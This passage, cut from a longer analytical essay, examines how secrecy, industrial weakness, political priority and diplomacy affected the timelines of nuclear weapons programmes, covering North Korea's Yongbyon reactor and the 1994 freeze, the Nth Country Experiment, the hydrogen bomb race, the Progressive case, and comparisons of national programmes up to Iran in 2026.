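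His start date of 1980 is also uncertain. Woo, in *Peaceful origins of North Korea's nuclear programme in the Cold War period*, warns that the history of the weapons programme will stay hidden for now because reliable data are lacking. The date may be based on little more than the construction of a larger reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea began in 1979 or 1980. If its leaders decided to build a bomb later, the project took less than 29 years.

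The larger reactor started up in 1986. It generates only about 5 megawatts of electricity, but it can make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. Analysts usually describe it as a copy of Calder Hall, a British power station that also made plutonium for weapons. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, cites an October 1956 account of Calder Hall in the British magazine *The Engineer*. Braun and Chyba (2004) write in *Proliferation Rings* that North Korea built its reactors from technical literature of this kind. However, a British minister told the House of Lords that although the design was unclassified and had appeared in technical journals, the government did not know whether North Korea had used them (Hansard, 1993).

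Britain had learned to build graphite reactors largely by itself after the American cut-off of 1946, so the United States alone could not have kept this knowledge secret. The gas-graphite design also avoided some supply controls. Arms Control Wonk's *Why Does North Korea Have a Gas-Graphite Reactor?* (2009) gives the usual explanation for North Korea's choice, which is that such a reactor needs neither enriched uranium nor heavy water, both of which suppliers had withheld from India.

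The Yongbyon reactor's design is comparatively simple to copy, but North Korea still bought many goods for it abroad, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Yongbyon reactor and fuel cycle* (2014). Construction took six or seven years, while Britain built its first reactor at Windscale, which was far larger, in three. This suggests that weak industry slowed North Korea more than any gap in the published designs.

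North Korea began reprocessing in 1989. Unnamed American officials, cited by Braun and Chyba, said that it bought 20 tons of tributyl phosphate from a Chinese company around 2002. European plants used the same liquid for solvent extraction, which suggests that North Korea may have used that method too. Much of the chemistry had been public since the 1950s.

### What the freeze stopped

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea had to declare its plutonium in 1992. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives the declared amount as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more. Braun and Chyba put the diverted plutonium at several kilograms and cite CIA estimates that the country had extracted enough for at least two weapons.

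In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. Alvarez (2020), an American official who visited Yongbyon soon after the crisis, writes that the United States and North Korea had been preparing for war and that the spent fuel held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. In October the two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and related plants under inspection in exchange for light-water reactors with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2022, *North Korea (DPRK) Nuclear Program*).

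The freeze lasted just over eight years, during which the small reactor could have made plutonium for about eight more bombs. The 8,000 rods stayed in storage. Albright (1994) warned in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel* that their magnesium casing was already corroding, which could have given North Korea an argument for reprocessing them. Work also stopped on two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, which Braun and Chyba estimate could together have made enough plutonium for 30 to 50 weapons a year. North Korea never finished either. American visitors in January 2004 thought the 50-megawatt reactor was in extensive disrepair, and NTI's *Taecheon 200MWe Nuclear Reactor* reports no significant change to the 200-megawatt reactor since 2002.

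The delay to the first test was probably shorter than the freeze. North Korea took three years and ten months to test after the freeze ended. If it had reprocessed the rods in late 1994 and kept to the same pace, it would have tested in about August 1998, eight years earlier than it did. But that pace may have depended on weapon work done during the freeze. The agreement stopped reactors and reprocessing, but engineers can design and test many parts of a bomb without plutonium. Hecker and colleagues, who grade each part of the programme by year, mark weapon design and testing in red, their colour for bad developments, as early as 1992–94. The famine of the mid-1990s would also have slowed the programme even without a freeze.

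A reasonable estimate is that the freeze delayed the test by five to eight years. This seems to be the longest delay from any single measure in the programmes covered so far, and it came from an agreement with inspectors on site. The estimate assumes that North Korea would otherwise have continued its work undisturbed. But the alternative in 1994 might have been a war, and nobody can say how much of the programme would have survived it.

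The estimate is less certain because North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for two bombs before 1994. If so, the freeze did not deprive it of the material for a first one. Khan reportedly told Pakistani investigators that he had seen what he took to be three nuclear warheads in North Korea in 1999, but this is weak evidence, since he could hardly have checked what was inside them. *Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2023) puts the number of weapons in 2001 at zero. Even a state with two bombs, however, has good reason not to use one in a test. Braun and Chyba describe an American fear that North Korea would feel free to test once it had more warheads than it needed in reserve. The frozen rods held the plutonium for such a surplus, so the freeze probably delayed the test even if North Korea already had a crude device.

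### Missiles for centrifuges

While Yongbyon stood idle, North Korea worked on enrichment out of the inspectors' sight. According to Braun and Chyba, it sped up a small research effort after signing the agreement. It had been dealing with Pakistan since about 1993 over the Nodong, a North Korean ballistic missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. Pakistan was short of foreign currency, and that year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components. Pakistani officials denied the trade until April 2004, when their government released parts of a confession by Khan.

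Braun and Chyba argue that such trades among developing countries could eventually make export controls irrelevant. This one avoided Western suppliers and banks because North Korea could offer missiles instead of money, but it did not quickly lead to an enrichment plant. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. Six years later, Wood and colleagues reported only traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but no evidence of a plant.

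That evidence came on 12 November 2010, when North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, into a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes the plant as modern. His hosts also showed him the early construction of a light-water reactor and said they were building it entirely with North Korean resources and talent. Twelve years had passed since Khan's reported first deliveries, so North Korea presumably had to make or buy much that he did not provide. Khan's network affected the later growth of the arsenal much more than the date of the first bomb, which used plutonium from Yongbyon.

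### A failed test and a better one

In December 2002 North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and removed their monitoring equipment. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about the same time and restarted the reactor in March 2003. When the American visitors came in January 2004, the storage pond no longer held the 8,000 rods, and North Korean scientists said they had reprocessed them all in six months. If so, the plutonium was ready almost three years before the first test.

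North Korea may have spent those three years working on the weapon, or it may have held back while it negotiated with the United States and its neighbours. The weak explosion of 2006 suggests that it had trouble with the weapon itself, since every earlier state's first test had worked. Implosion is also harder to learn from publications than reactor design, so the weapon is where missing knowledge most plausibly delayed North Korea.

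The two and a half years between the tests do not measure that delay exactly either, because the designers may have been ready before their government was willing to test. Under a 2007 agreement, inspectors returned and monitored the shutdown of several plants until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. The second, better test followed a month later.

The 29 years divide roughly as follows.

| Period | Length | What North Korea was doing |
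|---|---|---|
| 1980 – October 1994 | 14 years | Building the reactor and reprocessing plant, and producing the first spent fuel |
| October 1994 – December 2002 | 8 years | Observing the freeze at Yongbyon |
| December 2002 – October 2006 | 4 years | Reprocessing the stored fuel and preparing a weapon |
| October 2006 – May 2009 | 2½ years | Improving the weapon, with a partial shutdown from 2007 |

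Building therefore took about 14 years, and the freeze lasted eight. Technical trouble with the weapon probably accounts for two to six of the remaining years, and further negotiations for some of the rest. The dispute over inspections also took up much of 1992–94, so bargaining may have delayed the program by as much as ten years in all.

North Korea's construction seems less slow when compared with India's. India took about eight years from agreeing to buy a reactor to first reprocessing its fuel, and it had a Canadian reactor and American plant designs. North Korea took nine or ten years from the start of construction to reach the same point, and no foreign government supplied its reactor or plant designs. It then had to wait for its small reactor to produce enough spent fuel. Better industry might have saved North Korea several years. Learning any secret the United States still kept would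 have helped less, except perhaps one about the weapon itself.

### Why a poor and isolated state succeeded

Hymans argues that bomb projects run well when leaders respect their scientists' professional standards, and that weak state institutions encourage leaders to interfere. This may help explain why North Korea's project would have taken about 21 years even without the freeze. It is less useful for explaining why North Korea succeeded while Libya, which was richer and also bought from Khan, failed.

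North Korea chose a reactor it could run without importing enriched uranium or heavy water. CISAC's *DPRK History* calls the country's pursuit of the bomb "deliberate, determined, and patient". Isolation made patience easier, because North Korea had far less to lose than South Korea or India. South Korea gave up a bomb project in the 1970s partly because it depended on American protection, and India's leaders had to consider how a test would affect their supplies and aid. North Korea did respond to pressure in 1994, but that pressure included a threat of war and came with an offer of two reactors.

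United Nations sanctions cannot explain North Korea's slow progress before 2006, because the Security Council set up its North Korean sanctions committee in October of that year, days after the first test. National export controls were older and may have delayed the reactor and the centrifuges, but North Korea got around them by buying from China and Pakistan. The later sanctions may have made expansion slower and more expensive, although no good estimate exists of how much. Enforcement has weakened. The sanctions remained in force in September 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), but Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the committee still had no chair because Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees that year.

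### The arsenal in 2026

North Korea tested four more times after 2009. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a yield of 100 to 370 kilotons for the last test, in September 2017. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90.

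Most of that material must be uranium. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in 2008, and the yearbook puts the stock at about 40 kilograms at the start of 2025. It estimates the stock of highly enriched uranium at 330 to 1,860 kilograms. At 25 kilograms a bomb, a common rule of thumb, that would make 13 to 74 bombs, so a total of 90 implies either less uranium in each bomb or production near the top of the range. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a much higher estimate from a think tank.

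Enrichment is growing quickly. In June 2026 North Korea showed off another plant, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) places at Yongbyon. The panel cites an estimate by VERTIC, a verification research group, that the country's plants together could now make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By the same rule of thumb, this is enough for 15 bombs. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said that month that the North was making enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

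In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, reported a further extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency saw the extension by satellite because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms* reports that Grossi had said earlier in the year that the increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit. He added that the IAEA had seen nothing in particular to suggest that Russia was helping with the nuclear programme.

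## Secrecy about weapon design: the Nth Country Experiment and the hydrogen bomb

In the programmes covered so far, designers usually worked while others were still producing the fissile material, so it is hard to tell how much delay came from secrecy about design alone. An American experiment in the 1960s avoided this problem by asking a few young physicists to design a bomb only on paper. The hydrogen bomb allows another comparison, because it uses a fission bomb to set off fusion. The first five states to build one therefore already had fissile material and people who could make weapons, and mainly lacked the idea of how to make the one set off the other.

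### Three physicists and the open literature

The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. Intelligence analysts had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France's test in 1960 they began to speak of an "Nth" country. According to the National Security Archive, Livermore hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn moved to another job at the laboratory in 1966. None of the three had designed weapons before.

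Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, using only public sources and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case facial expressions gave something away. They also needed security clearances, because any design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed.

Livermore had expected the work to take one year, but it took almost three. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They worked part-time, for a total of about three person-years. They could have finished much sooner by designing a simple uranium bomb, but chose plutonium and implosion, partly because the problem was more interesting. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the design,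 pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

### Whether the design would have worked

Nobody built the device, so the only evidence of how well it would have worked is expert opinion. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the senior weapons designer who edited the report, had told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. That could mean anything from a few kilotons to many times more. The review by Eby and Germain was less favourable. Livermore's own calculations, made with computer programs that the three physicists could not use, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the yield was unwarranted. Censors have removed most of the details.

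Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that there is no public evidence that the design succeeded. He suspects it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, and notes that nothing in the report suggests that anyone except the designers expected it to work as planned. Records released since then weaken this last point a little, because Frank told officials at classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But Frank had helped to run the experiment, and the official who wrote the notice had learned about it from a briefing. It seems likely that the device would have exploded with some force, but unlikely that its designers could have known how much.

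### What the experiment left out

The experiment assumed that the imaginary country had plutonium, explosives plants and workshops. An appendix to the report estimated that a suitable reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff, whereas the design had taken three people. The gap would have been smaller if the experiment had included the engineers needed to turn the drawings into a weapon, but the plants would still have accounted for most of the cost.

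The three physicists also had advantages that many scientists in a weaker state would have lacked. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three could have done it. They had Livermore's computers and its library of unclassified reports. They knew that a bomb could work, and they could read two decades of post-1945 publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much information secrecy had kept from the Soviet Union or Britain in the 1940s.

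The Nth Country Experiment suggests that by the mid-1960s, secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb would not have delayed most new programmes by much. A state that needs about eight years to get plutonium, as India did, can spend three of them designing a bomb without losing any time. The exception would be a state whose design fails when tested, as North Korea's apparently did in 2006.

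American officials still think secrecy about weapon design is useful. The Energy Department has withheld even the list of public sources that the physicists used, presumably because the list would save a new programme some searching.

### From fission to fusion

Dobson and his colleagues thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. The first five states to develop hydrogen bombs all had test programmes. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who worked on the French weapon, compares how long each took to get from its first fission test to a hydrogen bomb. The table adds later dates for the Soviet Union and Britain, because it is disputed which of their tests was the first of a hydrogen bomb.

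| State | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953, or November 1955 | 4 years, or 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957, or November 1957 | 4 years 7 months, or 5 years 1 month |
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

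The Soviet Union's 1953 device used fusion but was a more limited type of weapon than its 1955 device, so many historians date the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955. Britain announced hydrogen bombs in May 1957, but *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that one of the devices tested that spring was very probably a large fission bomb. Britain's first fully successful test came in November. China's date could be earlier, because *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts a smaller test in December 1966 as the first, which would shorten the interval to two years and two months.

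Secrecy alone cannot explain these intervals, because the United States took longer than three of the other four countries even though no other country had a hydrogen bomb design to hide from it. The United States had to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, while the others knew that it was, at least after 1952.

### Why France took more than eight years

For most of the 1960s, the French government did not ask its scientists for a hydrogen bomb. Billaud directed Limeil, the laboratory near Paris that designed French weapons, from 1962 to 1966. He writes that the defence ministry refused every request to fund the research. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces wanted fission warheads for their aircraft and missiles first. De Gaulle agreed. In 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a test. De Gaulle wondered whether the work could go faster, but accepted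 that it would take a long time. In May 1963 he chose a large fission warhead for France's missile submarines.

De Gaulle changed his mind when he realised that China might have a hydrogen bomb before France. In January 1966 he demanded a test by "1968 at the latest". In April 1967 Michel Carayol, a physicist at Limeil, worked out the principle that the Americans had found in January 1951. France tested its first hydrogen bomb 16 months later, and a second device worked two weeks after that. The United States had taken about 22 months to go from the idea to a test.

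Counted from de Gaulle's order in 1966, the French hydrogen bomb took 31 months, almost the same as the 32 months between China's first fission test and its hydrogen bomb test. Low priority therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the two countries. The match is partly a coincidence, though. French physicists had been thinking about hydrogen bombs since the 1950s, and Chinese physicists began their research well before their country's first fission test. Zhang writes that the Chinese programme took just under seven years to reach the test of June 1967, so the table leaves out up to four years of its work.

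Computing power does not explain why China tested a hydrogen bomb before France. Limeil had an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful computers of its time, while China relied on slower machines it built itself. Billaud thought the French problem was conceptual. In 1965 he removed the head of Limeil's fusion branch, who wanted to use all the available computing power for a new program, because Billaud thought the laboratory first needed to understand what to calculate.

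French leaders caused some of the delay even after 1966. Ministers threatened to dismiss the head of the weapons directorate, and he replaced Billaud and another research manager with men who had little nuclear expertise. Carayol wrote up his idea in a short paper that did not stress its importance, and his superiors largely ignored it for five months. Billaud admits that he did not respond well to it either. He blames the political pressure for demoralising the staff, but his judgement of people deserves some caution, because he lost his own job as a result of that pressure and later disputed another scientist's claim to be the father of the French bomb. The pressure also came with the attention the project had lacked for years, and the solution followed within 15 months.

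### The British hint

In September 1967 Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, passed a brief technical message to the French military attaché in London. It reached the weapons directorate on 19 September, and the deputy director recognised at once that it supported Carayol's design. Two days later the directorate dropped the rival designs and concentrated on Carayol's. Billaud believes Cook acted with the British government's approval, to bargain for entry to the European Common Market, which de Gaulle opposed. France kept the message secret until 1996.

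Billaud estimates that the hint saved "one or two months". Carayol's design was already on the list of tests for the summer of 1968 after a meeting earlier that September, and Billaud thinks calculations would soon have shown the other designs to be inefficient. He had a reason to play down foreign help, since he was among those credited with the French success. Without the hint, he writes, the directorate would probably have tested a smaller device before a full-sized one. If both tests had not fitted into the same season, the hint might have saved about a year. It did not spare France the search for the principle, because Carayol had already found it.

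### Weakness or secrecy?

Priority fits the two extremes best. China, the fastest of the five states, worked on the hydrogen bomb from early in its programme, while France, the slowest, put it off. Weakness cannot explain the order, because China was also by far the poorest of the five and the richest came fourth. Differences in secrecy do not explain it well either. American secrecy applied to China at least as strictly as to France, and Chinese physicists had to search foreign newspapers for details.

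Secrecy could still have delayed every state that followed the United States without changing their order. France provides the clearest evidence of how long the delay might have been. If the principle had been public in January 1966, French scientists could have skipped the 15 months they spent finding it and the five months in which they neglected it. Secrecy therefore delayed them by at most 20 months from then on, and probably somewhat less, because they used part of that time to check their calculations against tests. Before 1966, secrecy may have made the project look more expensive and uncertain to a ministry that already didn't want to pay for it, but Billaud's account contains no evidence that the ministry would otherwise have agreed.

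Testing also gave away some secrets, because each atmospheric test released debris that other countries could collect and analyse. The Americans, British and Soviets could tell from French fallout that France had made no real progress, and Billaud regretted that France had not done the same with China's tests.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American government tried to stop a monthly magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, and later that month he granted an injunction. According to a press report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, the government argued that the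 article would speed up proliferation by helping foreign states that wanted a hydrogen bomb.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, counting from the first order (*The H-Bomb Case*). During that time, other people showed how hard it was to enforce. The magazine's editor said in a Minnesota Public Radio recording (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written an article on the subject after a week in public libraries. The court order barred the editor from saying whether that article was accurate. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the secret information, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

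The lawsuit probably made the article more useful to weapons scientists abroad, who would otherwise have had to guess whether an amateur's theory was right. By suing, the government indicated that at least some of the theory was correct.

No state is known to have built a hydrogen bomb sooner because of the article. The next state to claim one was India, in 1998, and many outside experts doubt that its device worked properly. This record makes the government's fear of rapid proliferation look exaggerated. It does not prove that publication was harmless, because few states without a hydrogen bomb could have used the information in 1979, since they needed a reliable fission bomb first.

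### Whether published ideas are enough

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge of weapon design as well as documents and equations. They conclude that if states stopped designing weapons and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A later generation would have to redo much of the work, even if it still had the textbooks.

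Their historical evidence includes the first Soviet and British bombs. The newspaper summary *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb despite having Fuchs's detailed description, and that Britain took longer than the Manhattan Project although British scientists had worked on the original. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries spent much of that time building reactors and reprocessing plants. Tacit knowledge did matter in those plants, but the total time does not show how much of it the weapon designers lacked.

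Livermore's early history is a better test. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that when the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Since Livermore did not have to make its own fissile material or discover any secrets, lack of experience is the obvious explanation. But its designers had also chosen to try new materials and techniques instead of copying a weapon that worked, so they would have faced some risk of failure even with more experience.

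The Nth Country Experiment counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument, that nobody can design a bomb without contact with experienced designers, because three newcomers produced a design that weapons experts took seriously. It does not refute what MacKenzie and Spinardi claim, because the three never had to cast an explosive, shape plutonium or assemble a device. Their overconfidence about the yield supports the claim. Designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the best computer programs still needed human judgement, and the three physicists had had no chance to acquire it. Frank told the officials he briefed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

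The French hydrogen bomb suggests that much of the judgement gained from building fission weapons carries over to thermonuclear ones. France turned Carayol's idea into two successful tests in less than a year and a half, without a visit from an American or British designer. Its teams had been building and testing fission weapons for years, so they already had much of the skill they needed. A state working on its first bomb would have had to acquire that skill along the way.

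Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. He notes that skills can become easier to obtain. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron usually needed someone trained at Berkeley, where Ernest Lawrence had invented it, whereas companies now sell particle accelerators. Weapon design has changed less in this respect. Dennis writes that American laboratories needed about ten years to train a fully capable designer and had only about 50 of them at the height of the Cold War, but those designers were refining an advanced arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, so their argument applies better to advanced weapons than to a state's first bomb.

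## The programmes compared: did weaker states lose more time than the main rival?

Weaker states got the bomb much later than the Soviet Union did, but for much of that time they had not yet decided to build one. The table lists the nine states that built a bomb after the United States, in the order they probably got it. It gives more than one figure where a date is disputed.

| State | Decision | First bomb | Calendar lag (years) | Project duration (years) | Main bottleneck | Outside help |
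|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 | 4.0 | Uranium ore, then plutonium | Spies at Los Alamos, uranium found in Germany |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 7.2 | 5.7 | Building the plutonium plants | Wartime work with the United States |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 14.6 | 5.1 | No decision until 1954, then reprocessing | Chemists trained in the wartime programme |
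| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 19.3 | 9.8 | Starting the Lanzhou enrichment plant | Soviet plants and training until 1960 |
| Israel | September 1957 | May 1967 (reported, untested) | About 22 | 9.7 | Building and running Dimona | French reactor and reprocessing plant |
| India | 1964 or 1972 | May 1974 | 28.8 | 10 or 2 | Political hesitation | Canadian reactor, American reprocessing designs |
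| South Africa | 1974 | About 1979 (untested) | About 34 | 5 | Enrichment | Some foreign nuclear trade |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1983–86 (tested May 1998) | 38–41 (52.9 to the test) | 11–14 (26 to the test) | Centrifuges | Stolen designs, European parts, probably a Chinese bomb design |
| North Korea | 1980 (uncertain) | October 2006 (weak), May 2009 | 61.2 to the first test | 26 or 29 | Making plutonium, then the 1994 freeze | Soviet training, published reactor designs |

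The longest calendar lag is 15 times the shortest. North Korea's project, the longest, took about seven times as long as the Soviet one, but every other state probably had a bomb within 14 years of its decision. Ranking the states by project length instead of calendar lag also changes their order. France finished its project faster than Britain, and South Africa was about as fast as France. India was either slow or the fastest of all, depending on whether its project began with Shastri's compromise of 1964 or Gandhi's decision of 1972.

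From France down, each government decided to build a bomb only after about half or more of its state's calendar lag had passed. These states' histories give little sign that secrecy lengthened that wait by making a bomb look too uncertain or expensive to try. French governments were divided and short of money, India's leaders had moral and economic objections, and Pakistan decided soon after losing a war. But governments rarely leave records of projects they never seriously considered, so this lack of evidence is only weak evidence that secrecy had no such effect.

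Weaker states still took longer to build a bomb once they had decided to do so. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and South Africa took four to six years, while China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea took nearly ten years or more. If secrecy explains that difference, its effect should also appear in comparisons across a larger group of projects, including those that failed.

### Seven successes out of seven, then three out of ten

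Hymans compared 17 projects, starting with the American one. He counted only states that decided on a dedicated effort to get the bomb, not those that merely explored the option. His figures for each project follow, in years.

| Project began | Succeeded | Abandoned | Unresolved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None | None |
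| From 1970 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 | Iran 26 |

All seven early projects succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Experts had mostly expected later projects to do better. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make bombs. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear weapons programme, still estimated that any well-industrialised society with the money and determination could build a bomb in less than three years.

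If success had nothing to do with when a project began, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be only about 0.6%. But that figure depends on the list of projects, which probably leaves out some early failures. The list omits Germany's wartime project and Sweden's weapons research, which lasted years before Sweden gave up in the 1960s. It also omits Yugoslavia's efforts of 1954–65, which the underlying dataset treats as exploration. Adding one of these three to the early group raises the chance of such a lopsided result to about 2%, adding two to 5%, and adding all three to 9%.

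Yugoslavia shows how such omissions can happen. In 1974 its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a nuclear weapons project, but the original dataset classed it as exploratory too. Hymans thinks the coders downgraded it because it achieved nothing, and he reclassified it as a weapons project. If coders tend to reclassify failures as exploration, success rates will look too high, especially for poorly documented early projects.

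The averages are even less reliable than the success rates. Without North Korea, the later average falls from 17 years to 11.5. Hymans also dates the end of Pakistan's project to 1990, though Pakistan probably had a bomb by 1986. If we count Pakistan's project as 11 to 14 years and leave out the eight years of North Korea's freeze, the three later successes took 12 or 13 years on average. That is still longer than the early average, but the gap is about half as large.

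Averaging only the successes also has the opposite problem, because it ignores states that tried for a long time without getting a bomb. Libya's project ran for 33 years without producing one, so a Libyan bomb would have taken longer than that. Statisticians can include such cases by treating an unfinished project as one that would have lasted longer than it did. Applied to Hymans's figures, with Iran's project extended to 2026, this method gives a median of 29 years for the later projects and six for the earlier ones. However, only North Korea, Libya and Iran are left in the later group by the 29-year mark. The method also assumes that governments abandon projects for reasons unrelated to how well they are going, which is unlikely.

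### Why projects failed, and why South Africa's did not

The six abandoned projects ended for different reasons. A war and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's project in 1991. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Hymans is cautious about calling that project over, because Iraq rebuilt its own after an Israeli air strike in 1981. South Korea gave up its project because it depended on American protection, and Brazil's leaders gave up theirs after civilian rule returned. The other two, Libya and Yugoslavia, had plenty of time but made little progress.

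Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle for any of them. Libya bought centrifuge designs and components from Khan and still could not build a plant. Iraq had Zippe's published report and also tried electromagnetic separation, a wartime American method that had long been largely public. By the start of the war, its own plants had made far too little enriched uranium for a bomb. But Iraq also held tens of kilograms of highly enriched reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied under IAEA safeguards, and in 1990 it began a crash programme to divert that fuel for a single bomb. The war stopped this programme, so Iraq's nine years should not count as a technical failure in the way that Libya's 33 do.

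South Africa succeeded in about five years, even though it began in the same decade as Libya and Yugoslavia. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had built six bombs and then dismantled them. The project appears short partly because South Africa had begun its enrichment programme before 1974, so Hymans's starting date leaves out some of the hardest work. South Africa also mined its own uranium and used the simple type of uranium bomb, which needs no implosion. Still, its success shows that a fairly small and increasingly isolated state could get the bomb in the 1970s.

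### Iran in late 2026

Hymans dates the start of Iran's project to 1985, which would make it 41 years old in 2026. That figure almost certainly overstates how long Iran has been trying to build a bomb. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful.

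Iran nevertheless got much further than Iraq or Libya in making its own material for a bomb. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Weapons grade is about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Grossi has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from this stock if it decided to. The Arms Control Association judges in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the stockpile probably survived the bombing. Iranian officials said after the attack that they had stopped enriching because of the damage.

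On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious decree against nuclear weapons. In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country still held to the decree and had not decided whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). By mid-November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, had called for Iran to leave the treaty, according to the Romanian outlet Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*.

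The strikes probably delayed Iran's production of enriched uranium, but nobody outside Iran can say how long they delayed a bomb. Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 the IAEA could not locate the highly enriched uranium or another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about in June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors had been due there on the day the bombing began. But Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

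Iran's record before 2025 is more informative about delay. It had the enriched uranium and access to decades of published work on weapon design, but there is no public evidence that it had built a bomb. It therefore seems to have been waiting mainly for a political decision. Sanctions, inspections and the threat of attack may have influenced that decision, but secrecy about nuclear science can hardly have done so.

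### Why later projects took longer

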